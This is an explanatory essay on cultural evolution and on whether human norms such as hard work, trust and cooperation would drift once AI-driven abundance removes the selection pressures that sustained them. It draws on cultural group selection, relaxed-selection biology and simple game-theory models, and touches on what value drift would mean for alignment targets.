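# Human Values after AI Abundance: Would Norms Drift Once They No Longer Have to Work?

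## How norms are passed on, and what advanced AI would change

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the habits, beliefs and rules that people learn from one another. Researchers who study it have argued that many social rules lasted because the people or groups who kept them did better than those who did not. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove much of that advantage. If machines supplied wealth, safety and labour to everyone, whatever their beliefs, a community that dropped its old rules could live as well as one that kept them. What would then happen to human values is an open question, as is whether people whose values were shifting could still guide AI systems.

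### Norms, values and culture

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect each other to follow, and they disapprove of or punish those who break it. Philosophers and psychologists use the word in much this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, for example, describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, maintained by social pressure. A value is a lasting view of what is good or worth pursuing, held by one person or shared by a group. Someone can hold a value without treating it as a norm, as when a person values solitude but doesn't expect it of others. People can also follow a norm they don't value, such as an office dress code they think is silly.

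Hard work is a useful example because it is usually both a norm and a value. *Raising Children to Work Hard* (Lindbeck and Nyberg, 2006) defines a work norm as the expectation that able-bodied people support themselves by working and do not live on handouts. People may follow such a norm because their neighbours would look down on them for being idle, or because their upbringing has shaped what they want and they would feel guilty even if nobody were watching. In the second case, the norm is hard to tell from a value.

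Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation and other social learning, and that can affect what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats this definition as typical of the field. On this definition, culture exists in individual minds, and "Danish culture" is shorthand for what most Danes have learned from others.

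In the handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) give three conditions for culture to evolve: people differ, they pass on what they have learned, and some variants survive and spread better than others. This process does not require genes or exact copying. In their example, a young hunter makes his arrows the average length of those used by the three best hunters in his community, which may be a length nobody has used before. If everyone learns this way and one length works best, arrows will tend towards that length over the generations, even though no one understands aerodynamics.

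In functional selection, the same process acts on norms. A norm spreads or survives because it makes the people or groups who hold it more successful, whether or not they know it does. Chudek and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant women from eating fish that carry dangerous toxins. They note that people who follow such well-adapted customs often explain them only as custom.

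Researchers use even "culture" and "social learning" inconsistently, according to *Cultural evolution*, a review of the field's theoretical problems by Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024). The philosopher Elliott Sober raised an older doubt in 1991. Social scientists, he argued, mostly want to know why people adopt one idea and not another, and if psychology answers that, evolutionary language may only restate the answer. Richerson and Boyd replied that people are poor at guessing what individual habits of learning add up to across a whole population. Their reply seems right in one respect for the question of abundance, because it is hard to work out by intuition what happens to a population when one influence on its learning disappears.

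### Who learns from whom

Children learn from their parents, which is called vertical transmission, from other elders such as teachers and leaders (oblique transmission), and from people of their own age (horizontal transmission), as described in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024). If children could learn a norm only from their parents, a norm that left its holders childless would die with them. But a norm that also spreads through schools and friendships can persist even if its holders have fewer children, because people from other families can adopt it.

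People seem to learn their values more from parents than from peers, and what they learn from peers changes faster. Drawing on research in developmental psychology, Lindbeck and Nyberg conclude that peers mostly influence everyday behaviour and passing attitudes, while parents probably play the key role in shaping enduring norms such as those about work. *Context congruence*, a study of how people pass on what they have learned, adds a reason why this pattern might persist. Its participants tended to teach novices what they had learned from experts, and to share with peers what they had learned from peers. A woman who learned her attitude to work from her father may therefore teach it to her own children, even if she picked up different ideas from friends in between.

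Learners also differ in what they respond to. In individual learning, a person learns from direct experience, as when a young carpenter notices that working longer days brings in more money. A content preference is a stable leaning towards a trait itself, regardless of who holds it. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the example of a learner who favours larger tennis rackets no matter who owns them. Similarly, someone who enjoys being busy will readily adopt a norm of hard work.

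Conformity means copying the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. Suppose, using Egozi and Ram's proportions, that 60 percent of the adults in a town believe in hard work. If the young copied adults at random, 60 percent of them would take up the belief, so if 80 percent do, they are conforming. Prestige bias means copying people because others admire or defer to them. For example, a trainee might keep a celebrated surgeon's hours because everyone looks up to the surgeon, whether or not those hours contributed to the surgeon's skill.

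Researchers have not settled how common these habits are. Chudek and colleagues report that in experiments some people conform in the strict sense while others ignore the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cultural evolution cites philosophers who find the case for both conformity and prestige bias weaker than it first looks.

### Three meanings of a "good" norm

People who call a norm good may mean that it helps those who hold it survive and have children, that it helps their group last, or that it is morally right. An argument about the future of values quickly goes wrong if it switches between these meanings.

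If a tribe has a norm that young men should be ready to die in battle, those who honour it most will, on average, leave fewer children than comrades who hang back. Darwin saw that a tribe with many courageous men could nonetheless defeat a tribe with few, so competition between tribes might favour courage even while selection within each tribe worked against it. If the tribe wins, and the war was an unprovoked raid for its neighbours' land, then the norm has left its holders with fewer descendants, helped the group to last, and contributed to a wrong.

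A norm is maladaptive if it lowers the survival or reproduction of those who hold it, whether or not it is morally wrong. Chudek and colleagues list lifetime celibacy and suicidal warfare as examples, yet few people would condemn a nun who spends her life nursing strangers. Similarly, a norm of working seventy hours a week might make a country rich and well armed but leave couples little time for children. Whether its people are right to despise those who work less is a separate moral question.

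So functional selection can support a norm in at most the first two senses. A norm's survival is weak evidence that it is right, and losing a norm that selection had preserved is not automatically a moral loss.

### The abundance scenario

Suppose that AI systems and robots can do nearly all the work that people now do, and that societies share the output widely enough that nobody's living depends on the norms they hold. The technology doesn't guarantee such sharing, and the owners of the machines might keep most of the income. People inside the industry treat the matter as open. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the AI company's new institute is asking, among other things, how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth. If the output weren't widely shared, people would have to please whoever controlled the supply, and loyalty or deference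 might help them make a living as diligence once did. Selection would then favor different norms but be no weaker than before.

Welfare states offer a partial preview. Lindbeck and Nyberg modelled the choice that parents face. Loving parents will help a child who fails to earn a living, and the child knows it, so any threat to withhold help is empty. A conscience about work succeeds where the threat fails, because it makes idleness unpleasant without anyone having to enforce anything later. It has a cost too: a child who tries hard and fails anyway suffers shame on top of a low income, and the parents mind that. When the state insures the child against failure, parents generally have less to gain from instilling the norm. (The model allows an exception for families who would help only after a failure, where modest insurance can at first strengthen the norm.)

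The survey evidence loosely fits this pattern. In World Values Survey figures from the 1990s, only 2 percent of Danish respondents named hard work as an especially important quality for children to learn at home, the lowest share among 42 countries. The next six lowest shares were in Sweden, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Austria and West Germany. In regressions on up to 9,338 people in relatively rich countries, each additional percentage point of national income spent on social programs was associated with a drop of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points in the chance that a respondent named hard work, depending on the controls.

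This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. Social spending varies only between countries and survey years, so there are far fewer real comparisons than respondents, and countries with large welfare states differ from others in many ways. Respondents could also pick at most five qualities from a list of eleven, so a Dane who left out hard work may still have valued it but cared more about five others.

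Abundance would go further than any welfare state has. Taxes on work help to pay for benefits, so a country whose people all abandoned the work norm would soon struggle to fund them. If machines did the work, that constraint would disappear. The young carpenter would no longer discover that longer days bring in more money, and people who copied the most prosperous in town would not necessarily be copying the most diligent. This is relaxed selection, the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to maintain a trait. Conformity, prestige bias and content preferences do not depend on work bringing in money, so they would continue and have relatively more influence on norms.

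Forecasts of when such AI might arrive differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He uses the term for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered a more capable system, one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, gave 2050 as the median date. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction,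 gave 2047. Some of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's comes from the different definitions. Some may come from excessive caution, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress. Neither forecast covers manual work or how output is shared, so abundance could come well after AGI in either sense.

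### Three questions

An alignment target is whatever the makers of an AI system want it to follow, such as people's present wishes, the wishes they would have after careful reflection, or a written set of principles. All of these draw on human values at a particular time, so a change in values could matter for AI as well as for the people whose values change.

Value drift is large, lasting change in what people value that those who held the earlier values would not have endorsed on reflection. Not every change would be a worry. A coal miner of 1900 might be delighted that his great-grandchildren work thirty hours a week and think nothing of it. But if he learned that they see no point in doing anything difficult, and was still displeased after hearing their side and thinking it over, that would count as drift.

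Whether values are likely to drift under abundance depends on how much functional selection was holding norms in place, and on where the remaining influences would push them. Drift might be slow, since norms can outlive their uses. Its speed matters because a shift over a thousand years would leave far more time to notice and respond than a shift over thirty. Even likely and fast drift would not necessarily make humans unsuitable as an alignment target, because some targets depend much more than others on what people happen to want at the moment.

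## Functional selection on norms and how strong it has been

Researchers have tried to measure functional selection on norms in a few settings, including clan wars and banking reform, and their results suggest that its effects take from a few years to a thousand years.

### Selection, choice, taste and imitation

Functional selection requires that a norm help its followers succeed and that their success bring the norm more followers. Imagine a valley where some villages require every field to lie fallow one year in three and scold anyone who ploughs early, while other villages have no rule. The villages with the rule keep their soil fertile. Families elsewhere go hungry and leave, and after two centuries most of the valley follows the rule, even if nobody ever knew that leaving fields fallow restores the soil.

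The same rule could spread in other ways. If a farmer compares harvests, concludes that resting the soil improves them and persuades her village to adopt the rule, that is deliberate choice. People who simply like the look of a meadow in flower have a content preference for fallow fields, and would favour the rule even if it reduced their harvest. Children who do whatever their elders did are only imitating, and would pass on a harmful rule as readily as a useful one. In real societies these causes mix, and knowing that a rule is useful isn't enough to tell which of them made it last.

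Nunn, in *History as evolution*, describes practices that worked although the people who followed them apparently did not know why. Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash. The alkaline water lets the body absorb more niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease common among people who live mainly on maize. The Naskapi, caribou hunters in what is now eastern Canada, used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade in the fire and read the cracks to decide where to hunt. Caribou can learn to avoid hunters who follow a pattern, and people are bad at acting randomly, so a ritual that picked the place at random would have helped. The maize explanation rests on known chemistry, but the Naskapi one is closer to conjecture. Showing that the ritual brought in more meat would require comparing hunts with and without it, and showing that this is why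 it lasted would take further evidence.

Imitation alone cannot keep a practice useful, as a simple model in Nunn's chapter makes clear. Each generation chooses between two actions, only one of which suits current conditions. The right action pays β and the wrong one loses β. Some people pay a cost κ to find out which is right, and everyone else copies a random elder for free. With probability Δ, conditions change between generations and either action is equally likely to be right. The more people copy, the more likely it is that a copier is copying another copier, whose information may be long out of date. The two approaches pay equally well when the share of copiers is

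x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)),

provided that κ is greater than Δβ. If the right action pays 10, finding it costs 3 and conditions change with a probability of 10 percent, about 74 percent of people copy, and everyone earns 7 on average. If everybody copied, nobody would be checking, and the average payoff would fall to zero. The model gets its stable mix by assuming that whichever approach pays better gains followers, which is functional selection among individuals.

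### The case of bitter manioc

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia make it into a bread called casabe through a long process that includes a two-day wait before cooking. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this a standard example of a custom that solves a problem its followers don't understand. He argued that simpler cooking can remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness but leave enough cyanide to cause harm over many years. A woman who skipped the wait would save work and notice nothing wrong, so it seems only faithful copying could have preserved the step.

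The philosopher Lewens, in *Cultural Selection*, objects that blind copying cannot explain where an effective process came from. He gives more weight to human agency, judicious learning and a general taste for fermented foods. If people liked the flavour of manioc that had stood for two days, they would have kept the two-day wait because of this content preference, and safer bread would have been a side effect.

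People also had more evidence to learn from than Henrich's argument suggests. Badly prepared cassava can cause dizziness and vomiting within four to six hours of a meal. Soaking the root for four hours removes almost no cyanide, but a day can halve the amount and several days can cut it to less than a sixth. An attentive cook could have noticed that longer preparation made fewer people ill. This leaves open how people learned to prevent slow poisoning, where the harm comes too late to connect with any one meal. Many African communities adopted the crop, and cassava poisoning remains a serious public health problem there. This suggests that the remedy is not obvious, although hungry families may instead be cutting short a process they know is necessary.

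Most likely, people found the process by experiment and then kept it through some combination of taste, copying and remembered reasons. Showing that functional selection was at work would require evidence that households that skipped the wait raised fewer children or attracted fewer imitators. Norms of fairness, courage or hard work have effects that arrive late and fall on many people at once. This makes it less likely that anyone worked these norms out deliberately, but it also makes it even harder to prove that selection produced them.

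### Selection among people and among groups

Selection can act on norms through individuals and through groups. A person who prospers under a norm may have more children or attract more imitators. *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world* offers correlational evidence that people more inclined to trust, altruism and reciprocity do better at work, though a secure job could also make people more generous. In cultural group selection, a group's norms can cause it to expand or collapse, attract migrants from groups that are doing worse, or lead its neighbours to imitate it.

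The two levels often pull in opposite directions, and the Price equation, which George Price devised around 1970, keeps the accounts. Let z be 1 for a person who follows a norm and 0 for one who does not, and let w be the person's success, measured by how many people in the next generation learn from them. The change in the share of followers is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

where w̄ is average success. The covariance term is positive when followers are more successful than others. The remaining term is the average change in transmission, weighted by success, and it is negative when people who learn from followers tend not to take up the norm.

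Two hypothetical villages have 100 adults each, and each village needs a flood bank. In Eastbank, 80 people follow a norm of turning out to repair it, while in Westbank only 20 do. Everyone starts with a success score of 1 and gains an amount equal to the share of their village that turns out. Those who do the repairs lose 0.2 because of the effort.

| | Eastbank | Westbank |
|---|---|---|
| Success of each follower | 1.6 | 1.0 |
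| Success of each non-follower | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Number of learners in the next generation | 164 | 116 |
| Share following the norm, before | 80% | 20% |
| Share following the norm, after | 78% | 17% |

The share of followers falls within each village, because shirkers do better than the neighbours who protect them. Yet across the two villages combined it rises from 50 to 52.9 percent, because Eastbank grows much faster. In the equation, dividing the covariance of 0.04 by the average success of 1.4 gives the same gain of 2.9 percentage points. If one in twenty of those who learn from followers find the work tedious and drop the norm, the transmission term becomes −2.6 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

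The result also depends on how much the villages differ. If 55 people turned out in Eastbank and 45 in Westbank, with the same gains and losses, the share of people following the norm would fall by 3.4 percentage points in a generation. Let F be the share of all variation in the norm that lies between groups. Selection favours the norm only if the net gain to the group, divided by the loss to the individual, is greater than (1 − F)/F. In both examples, a village where everybody turns out does 0.8 better than one where nobody does, and a follower does 0.2 worse than a shirker in the same village, so the ratio is 4. In the original example F is 0.36, so the ratio has to exceed only 1.8. In the more similar villages F is 0.01, so the ratio would have to exceed 99.

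This is why advocates of cultural group selection care so much about how much groups differ. Using opinion surveys, they estimate that neighbouring peoples differ about ten times as much in their culture as in their genes. Conformity and punishment help keep villages distinct even when people move between them. Without such forces, Eastbank would eventually lose its advantage, because its shirkers would keep gaining on everyone else there.

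Lewens doubts that culture fits the equation neatly, because the equation needs a clear distinction between how many learners a person has and how closely those learners resemble that person. A girl may pick up her attitude to the flood bank from her mother, a teacher and a neighbour she admires, and there is no obvious way to divide the influence among them. His objection means that the measured strength of selection on a norm may depend partly on how the researcher decides to count, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

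### Clan extinction in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gathered ethnographers' records of groups in highland New Guinea that had ceased to exist. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of groups disappeared per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 percent. Among the Mae Enga, where by one estimate 35 percent of men died of war-related causes, 18 percent of clans disappeared. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

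Soltis and his co-authors estimated from rates like these that a norm that benefits the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a population of groups. A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that 5 percent of clans hold a norm that protects them completely, that a sixth of the other clans die out each generation, and that the surviving clans of both kinds split at the same rate to fill the gaps. The odds that a clan holds the norm then rise by a fifth per generation, and the norm reaches 90 percent of clans after 28 generations, or 700 years. No real norm protects a clan completely, so the pace would be slower unless the victors took most of the vacated land.

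The estimate is an upper limit on how quickly extinction could spread a useful norm, given how often groups disappeared. It does not identify a norm that spread this way. Defeated people also took their habits with them when they joined other clans, so a clan's norms could outlast the clan.

Turchin also points out that clans at war in New Guinea usually belonged to the same language group, and that whole language groups hardly ever died out, which is partly why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Wars between clans that shared a language could do little to select for or against norms common to all of them. He contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages each spread across enormous distances. The strength of selection between groups has therefore varied a lot with geography, and the figure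 of 500 to 1,000 years does not apply everywhere.

Imitation between groups can be quicker. German dye makers built the first industrial research laboratories in the nineteenth century and dominated the world market by 1900. After the Second World War, British and American governments, universities and firms copied German research institutions on a large scale. The copying took decades, but the British dye industry didn't have to die out before its successors could adopt the German model.

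### Firms, trust and markets

Firms fail far more often than nations or language groups, so selection among them could be much faster. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested whether competition between firms makes people more trusting. They reasoned that a firm under pressure needs its workers to sacrifice some of their own interests to help it, and that people who see their colleagues do this come to expect better of others. They measured trust with the standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

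Francois and colleagues' broadest evidence comes from US banking. Starting in the 1970s, states lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks and new branches at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust hardly changed for the first three years after a state let in outside banks, then began to rise. They estimate that the share of people who trusted others rose by 1.6 percentage points a year, after allowing for national changes and each state's own trend. Over a decade that would come to 16 points, which is surprisingly large for a banking law and a reason for some caution. Easier credit might also have made people more trusting by making them better off.

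Data on individual workers help with that objection. Francois and colleagues used a German survey that questioned the same people in 2003, 2008 and 2013 to compare workers who had changed industries. Among those who moved to a more competitive industry, trust rose on average by 4.5 percentage points for every 0.1 increase on an index of competition, and it fell among those who moved to a less competitive one. Workers who moved to more competitive industries earned, if anything, slightly less. Among 614 American workers, too, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. The fitted line implies that employees of used-car dealers, a very competitive trade, are about 16 points more likely to trust people than employees of firms that make chocolate from cacao beans, an industry where a few big firms make nearly all the sales.

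In a Paris laboratory, the same researchers gave people 10 euros in each of 19 rounds and paired them with a new stranger each time. The money each pair put into a common pot grew by half and was split equally, so each euro contributed returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it. Median contributions began at around 2 euros and fell below 1. In another version, a pair received its share only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair, and median contributions rose above 6 euros. Afterwards, 67 percent of those who had competed said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others. Generous rivals raised a player's trust as much as generous partners did, even though a generous rival made the player less likely to receive a share. So the players seem to have been learning about people in general, not just feeling pleased with their winnings.

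Francois and colleagues have good evidence that competition changes trust within a few years, but much weaker evidence that it does so by weeding out less cooperative firms, as functional selection requires. In the competitive game, someone who expects everyone else to contribute fully loses money by holding back, so much of the extra cooperation may have been ordinary self-interest. No pair went out of business, and nobody copied the survivors. The German workers changed after entering a new workplace, which suggests that people pick up attitudes at work but doesn't show how those workplaces got their norms.

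Norwegian savings banks, whose survival depended partly on the norms around them, provide some of the missing evidence. Ostergaard, Schindele and Vale followed these banks after deregulation in the 1980s, when about half of them disappeared. Banks were more likely to survive in communities with high social capital, meaning strong local networks, norms and trust. Commercial banks showed no such effect. Local people and other stakeholders jointly govern a savings bank, so its survival depends more on their cooperation, while an ordinary company may manage without it.

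Only some kinds of competition encourage good behaviour. In an experiment with people who already knew each other, *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014) found that competing against members of their own group made people less trustworthy but more willing to trust. A firm that ranks its staff against one another might therefore undo any gains in trustworthiness from competing with other firms. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews the wider literature and similarly concludes that competition can strengthen or erode moral behaviour, depending on the institutions around it.

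Markets may also shape how people treat strangers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other player has no say. Henrich and his co-authors ran such games in many small-scale societies and concluded that market integration, or how much people depend on buying and selling, explained a large part of the differences in behaviour. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* cites this conclusion alongside related work by Ensminger, who also found larger offers among people with more exposure to markets, and Tracer, who found only weak support for the link.

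Markets could select for fairness, since a trader who cheats loses customers. Alternatively, people may learn at market what strangers expect of them, or fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade. Other institutions matter as well. The Sukuma and the Pimbwe are two ethnic groups who share a village in Tanzania. The Sukuma, who have an elaborate system of village government, made some of the highest offers on record in the ultimatum game, while the Pimbwe, who have no such system, made quite low ones.

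### The dispute over cultural group selection

Few researchers doubt that groups compete and differ in their norms, but they disagree about how much of human cooperation this explains. Those who think it explains a lot, such as Richerson and Boyd, point to the scale of cooperation. When the Turkana of northern Kenya raid their neighbours for cattle, the average party has 315 men, most of them not close kin, and men who show cowardice are punished by their peers. Helping relatives and returning favours can't easily explain why men would risk death alongside so many strangers. Critics reply that human psychology evolved in small bands where almost everyone was a relative or a future partner, and that people now apply the same instincts to crowds. On that view, large-scale cooperation is a by-product of those instincts and owes little to competition between groups.

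Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested one prediction of the theory in Kenya. If groups with different norms have been competing, people should cooperate more readily with outsiders whose culture resembles their own. According to their abstract, as reproduced in *Cooperation*, they sampled 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples and found that cultural similarity between groups predicted cooperation. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) presents this as confirmation of the theory, but people might also prefer partners whose rules they understand, whether or not their groups had competed in the past.

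Fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, counts against any simple version of the theory in which the best norms spread across a whole region. People there cooperated mainly within small circles of trust, built on past favours and affection, rather than equally with everyone who shared their culture. Several ethnic groups had also lived side by side for a long time without the more successful ones absorbing the rest. These findings are weaker evidence against a version in which language, dress and local loyalty keep groups distinct and slow selection down.

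The evidence does not yet allow a confident estimate of how much group selection has mattered. According to Francois and colleagues, Richerson and his co-authors conceded in 2016 that there were too few quantitative studies to support much more than qualitative judgments. Lewens, who is sceptical of relying too heavily on selection to explain culture, leaves group selection out of his book because it is too complicated to treat briefly, but says he does not think it unimportant.

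Whether cooperation needs ongoing competition between groups is disputed, and the answer bears directly on abundance. Francois and colleagues argue that if group selection explains cooperation, the competition must still be happening, because free-riders always threaten to undermine a cooperative group. But punishment can sustain almost any norm when it is easy to inflict and painful to receive. Competition may therefore have determined which norms a group adopted without being needed to maintain them. If so, a society could keep cooperating long after its rivals had gone.

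### How soon a missing pressure would show

If selection favoured a norm but the norm held steady for many generations, something else must have been weakening it at about the same rate. In the flood-bank example, learners who found the work tedious weakened it. If selection stops and the weakening continues, the norm starts to decline about as fast as selection had been strengthening it.

Slow selection can therefore have offset only a slow decline in norms. In the New Guinea calculation, the odds that a clan holds a protective norm rise by a fifth per generation. If a steady loss had been cancelling that gain and the wars then stopped, a norm held by 90 percent of clans would fall to 88 percent after a generation and 81 percent after a century. Few people would notice the decline within their lifetimes.

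The loss of selection among individuals and firms could affect norms much sooner. Americans' trust began to respond about four years after competition increased, and German workers' trust moved both up and down between surveys five years apart. If competition at work has been sustaining people's trust in strangers, trust might begin to fall within a decade of losing that competition. Firms may well keep competing in a world of abundance, but if machines do the work, firms will have few human employees whose norms competition could affect.

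## What relaxed selection does, and which norms abundance would release

Biologists have followed many plants and animals after a pressure that shaped them weakened or disappeared. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed these cases and concluded that knowing which pressure has gone is not enough to predict what will happen. For example, it is fairly clear which traits will help squirrels when rattlesnakes move into their valley, but whether the squirrels keep their defences after the snakes leave depends on how much of a burden those defences are and what other uses they have.

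### Costly traits, cheap traits and traits with a second use

Traits that hinder survival or reproduction tend to disappear fast once they are no longer useful. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered form of an enzyme that their nervous system needs. The altered enzyme works less well, so where nobody sprays, resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, die more often in winter and get eaten more often. In one population of worms that had evolved resistance to cadmium, the resistance dropped sharply within 9 to 18 generations after people cleaned up the pollution. Non-resistant worms moving in from nearby probably sped this up.

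Traits that barely reduce fitness can persist after they stop being useful, because only chance mutations erode them. A comparison of trembling aspens, which can clone themselves, suggested that a clone's sexual fitness, judged by the share of its pollen that is viable, declines by only 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year. Other traits persist because they have a second use. One bushcricket species reproduces without males and no longer needs to hear mating calls, but it keeps some of its hearing, perhaps because this helps it avoid bats.

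Ground squirrels show how losing one selection pressure can affect two traits differently. California ground squirrels evolved resistance to rattlesnake venom and a set of defensive behaviours. In the Lake Tahoe basin, where they have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years, the resistance has almost vanished. But Tahoe squirrels still treat a rattlesnake as a threat and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels have been free of snakes for about 3 million years and have lost both defences.

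Lahti and colleagues offer two reasons why behaviour might outlast the body's defences. A behaviour that nothing triggers barely reduces fitness, and the brain systems behind it may also serve other purposes, such as spotting other predators. They admit that nobody has directly demonstrated the second effect in a wild population. It also hasn't been properly tested whether traits that reduce fitness more decay faster, because biologists have seldom measured the reduction and often don't know when the selection pressure eased.

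Relaxed selection can also increase variety. Where people put out food for medium ground finches, the birds' beaks vary more and no longer cluster around two sizes. Discover describes a genetic comparison of dogs, wolves and coyotes which found that dogs had accumulated more mutations that were mildly harmful. The researchers suggested that later selection could act on this extra variation, so relaxed selection may have harmed dogs slightly while making it easier to breed so many kinds of them.

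### Where the comparison with norms holds and where it breaks

Norms, too, have disadvantages and often more than one use. Suppose abundance has removed the benefit of following a norm, and its followers now attract 20 percent fewer learners than other people do. The odds that a person holds the norm then shrink by a fifth each generation, and a norm held by 90 percent of people falls to 50 percent in about ten generations. If followers attract only 1 percent fewer learners, the same fall takes about 219 generations, or more than 5,000 years.

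This arithmetic leaves out that people can quickly drop the norm they first learned, or see that it is weakening and write it into law. The closest biological parallel is behaviour that an animal adjusts within its own lifetime. Moose that grow up where people have wiped out the wolves are less watchful, but when wolves return, mothers who lose calves to them quickly become more watchful. Unlike moose, people can learn about a danger by reading about it, but a society may also misremember why it had a rule or decide that the danger was always a myth.

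People also drop norms that are dull, tiring or embarrassing, whereas selection on a mosquito depends on how many offspring it leaves. Abundance could remove the material penalty for following an outdated norm without making it any less tedious. But a person who breaks a norm, unlike a squirrel that fails to throw sand, faces punishment from others, which can continue long after the norm has stopped being useful.

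In NESCent's *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits*, Lahti says that modern technology shelters people from selection in many ways and that the effects are worth asking about, though he was referring to inherited traits. Biology suggests good questions to ask about a norm (what burden does it impose, what else does it do, who still enforces it?), but it can't reliably predict how quickly the norm will change.

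### Two views of slack

Slack is room to depart from what survival requires. In *Studies On Slack*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part increases an animal's food needs by 1 percent and is useless without the other two. Under perfect competition, animals with one part always lose to animals with none, so the species stays blind. If competition is weaker, some animals with one part survive by luck, and one of their descendants may eventually complete the eye.

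People with slack can likewise try things that may take years to succeed or never do. Alexander points to Xerox, which had a monopoly on photocopiers for decades and whose research centre invented laser printing and Ethernet, a way of linking computers in a network. A scientist with a secure job can spend ten years on a hard problem without needing to publish something for a yearly review. The same applies to kindness, since a shopkeeper who will eat well even if he loses a sale can tell customers that the shop next door is cheaper.

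Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, apply this hope to technological abundance. They expect people to take survival for granted, and images, stories and values to replace it as the force that shapes society. They think this would very probably lead to a great variety of ways of life, with people learning from those who live differently. Their argument explains why values would matter more under abundance, but it gives little reason to expect those values to be open and tolerant rather than, say, centred on rank.

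Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, took the opposite view in a talk at a San Diego workshop on life after artificial general intelligence. He argued that slack mostly produces drift, which is usually for the worse because there are far more ways to leave a good solution than to improve on it. One reader of Alexander's essay similarly objected that evolution can move in hundreds of thousands of directions at every step, so animals drifting without any pull towards an eye would never evolve one, however much slack they had.

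People can picture what they are looking for, so they do not search blindly. This answers the objection best where they can recognise success. A composer with a guaranteed income can hear whether a new piece is good, but a couple trying a new way of raising children may not know for twenty years whether it worked, and may never know how much of the result was due to them.

Alexander's examples also depend on some competition. He says that eyes would never spread without it, and that Xerox was not the first company to sell a personal computer. Slack let people at Xerox invent things, and rival firms helped find out which inventions were worth having. In a world where everyone was secure whatever they did, the experiments could continue, but the better ones would spread only if people could tell they were better.

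### Does cooperation need competition?

Millidge's main argument is that competition created the values people prize most. Individuals who band together can beat those who fight alone, so competition rewards cooperation. But cheats can exploit a cooperative group, so it needs ways to stop them. On his account, anger and envy evolved partly as such defences, affection helps allies stay together, and societies later developed these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice. Strong competition therefore needn't reduce life to a struggle for survival, since it also produced human kindness.

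He lists six conditions for this to work. The parties must:

- have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them
- gain from dealing with each other
- have to guard against cheating and deception
- remember past dealings, so that reputations matter
- communicate well
- lack the computing power to work out the best move every time, so that they rely on simple rules such as not stealing.

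Millidge mainly asks whether competing AI systems would develop values like ours, but the list is just as useful for thinking about people living in abundance. Such people would still remember, talk and need simple rules. Whether they had equal power would depend on who controlled the machines. If machines could detect every lie, people might have less use for honesty as a virtue. Millidge accepts that many human values would fade in a world where nobody could cheat, but thinks this might be good.

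The condition most at risk is that people gain from dealing with each other, and a standard model of repeated cooperation shows why. Suppose that two neighbours can help each other with repairs. If both help, each gains R = 3. If neither does, each gets P = 1. One who accepts help and gives none gets T = 5, but the other never helps again. If w is the chance that they will meet for another round, helping pays when

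w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these numbers, w has to be at least 50 percent. Giving both neighbours a guaranteed income doesn't change this threshold, because it adds the same amount to R, P and T. But if a household robot does most of the repairs, so that a person without a helpful neighbour gets 2.5 instead of 1, w has to be at least 80 percent. In this model, being able to manage almost as well alone undermines cooperation, while wealth as such does not. Abundance would probably bring both wealth and this independence.

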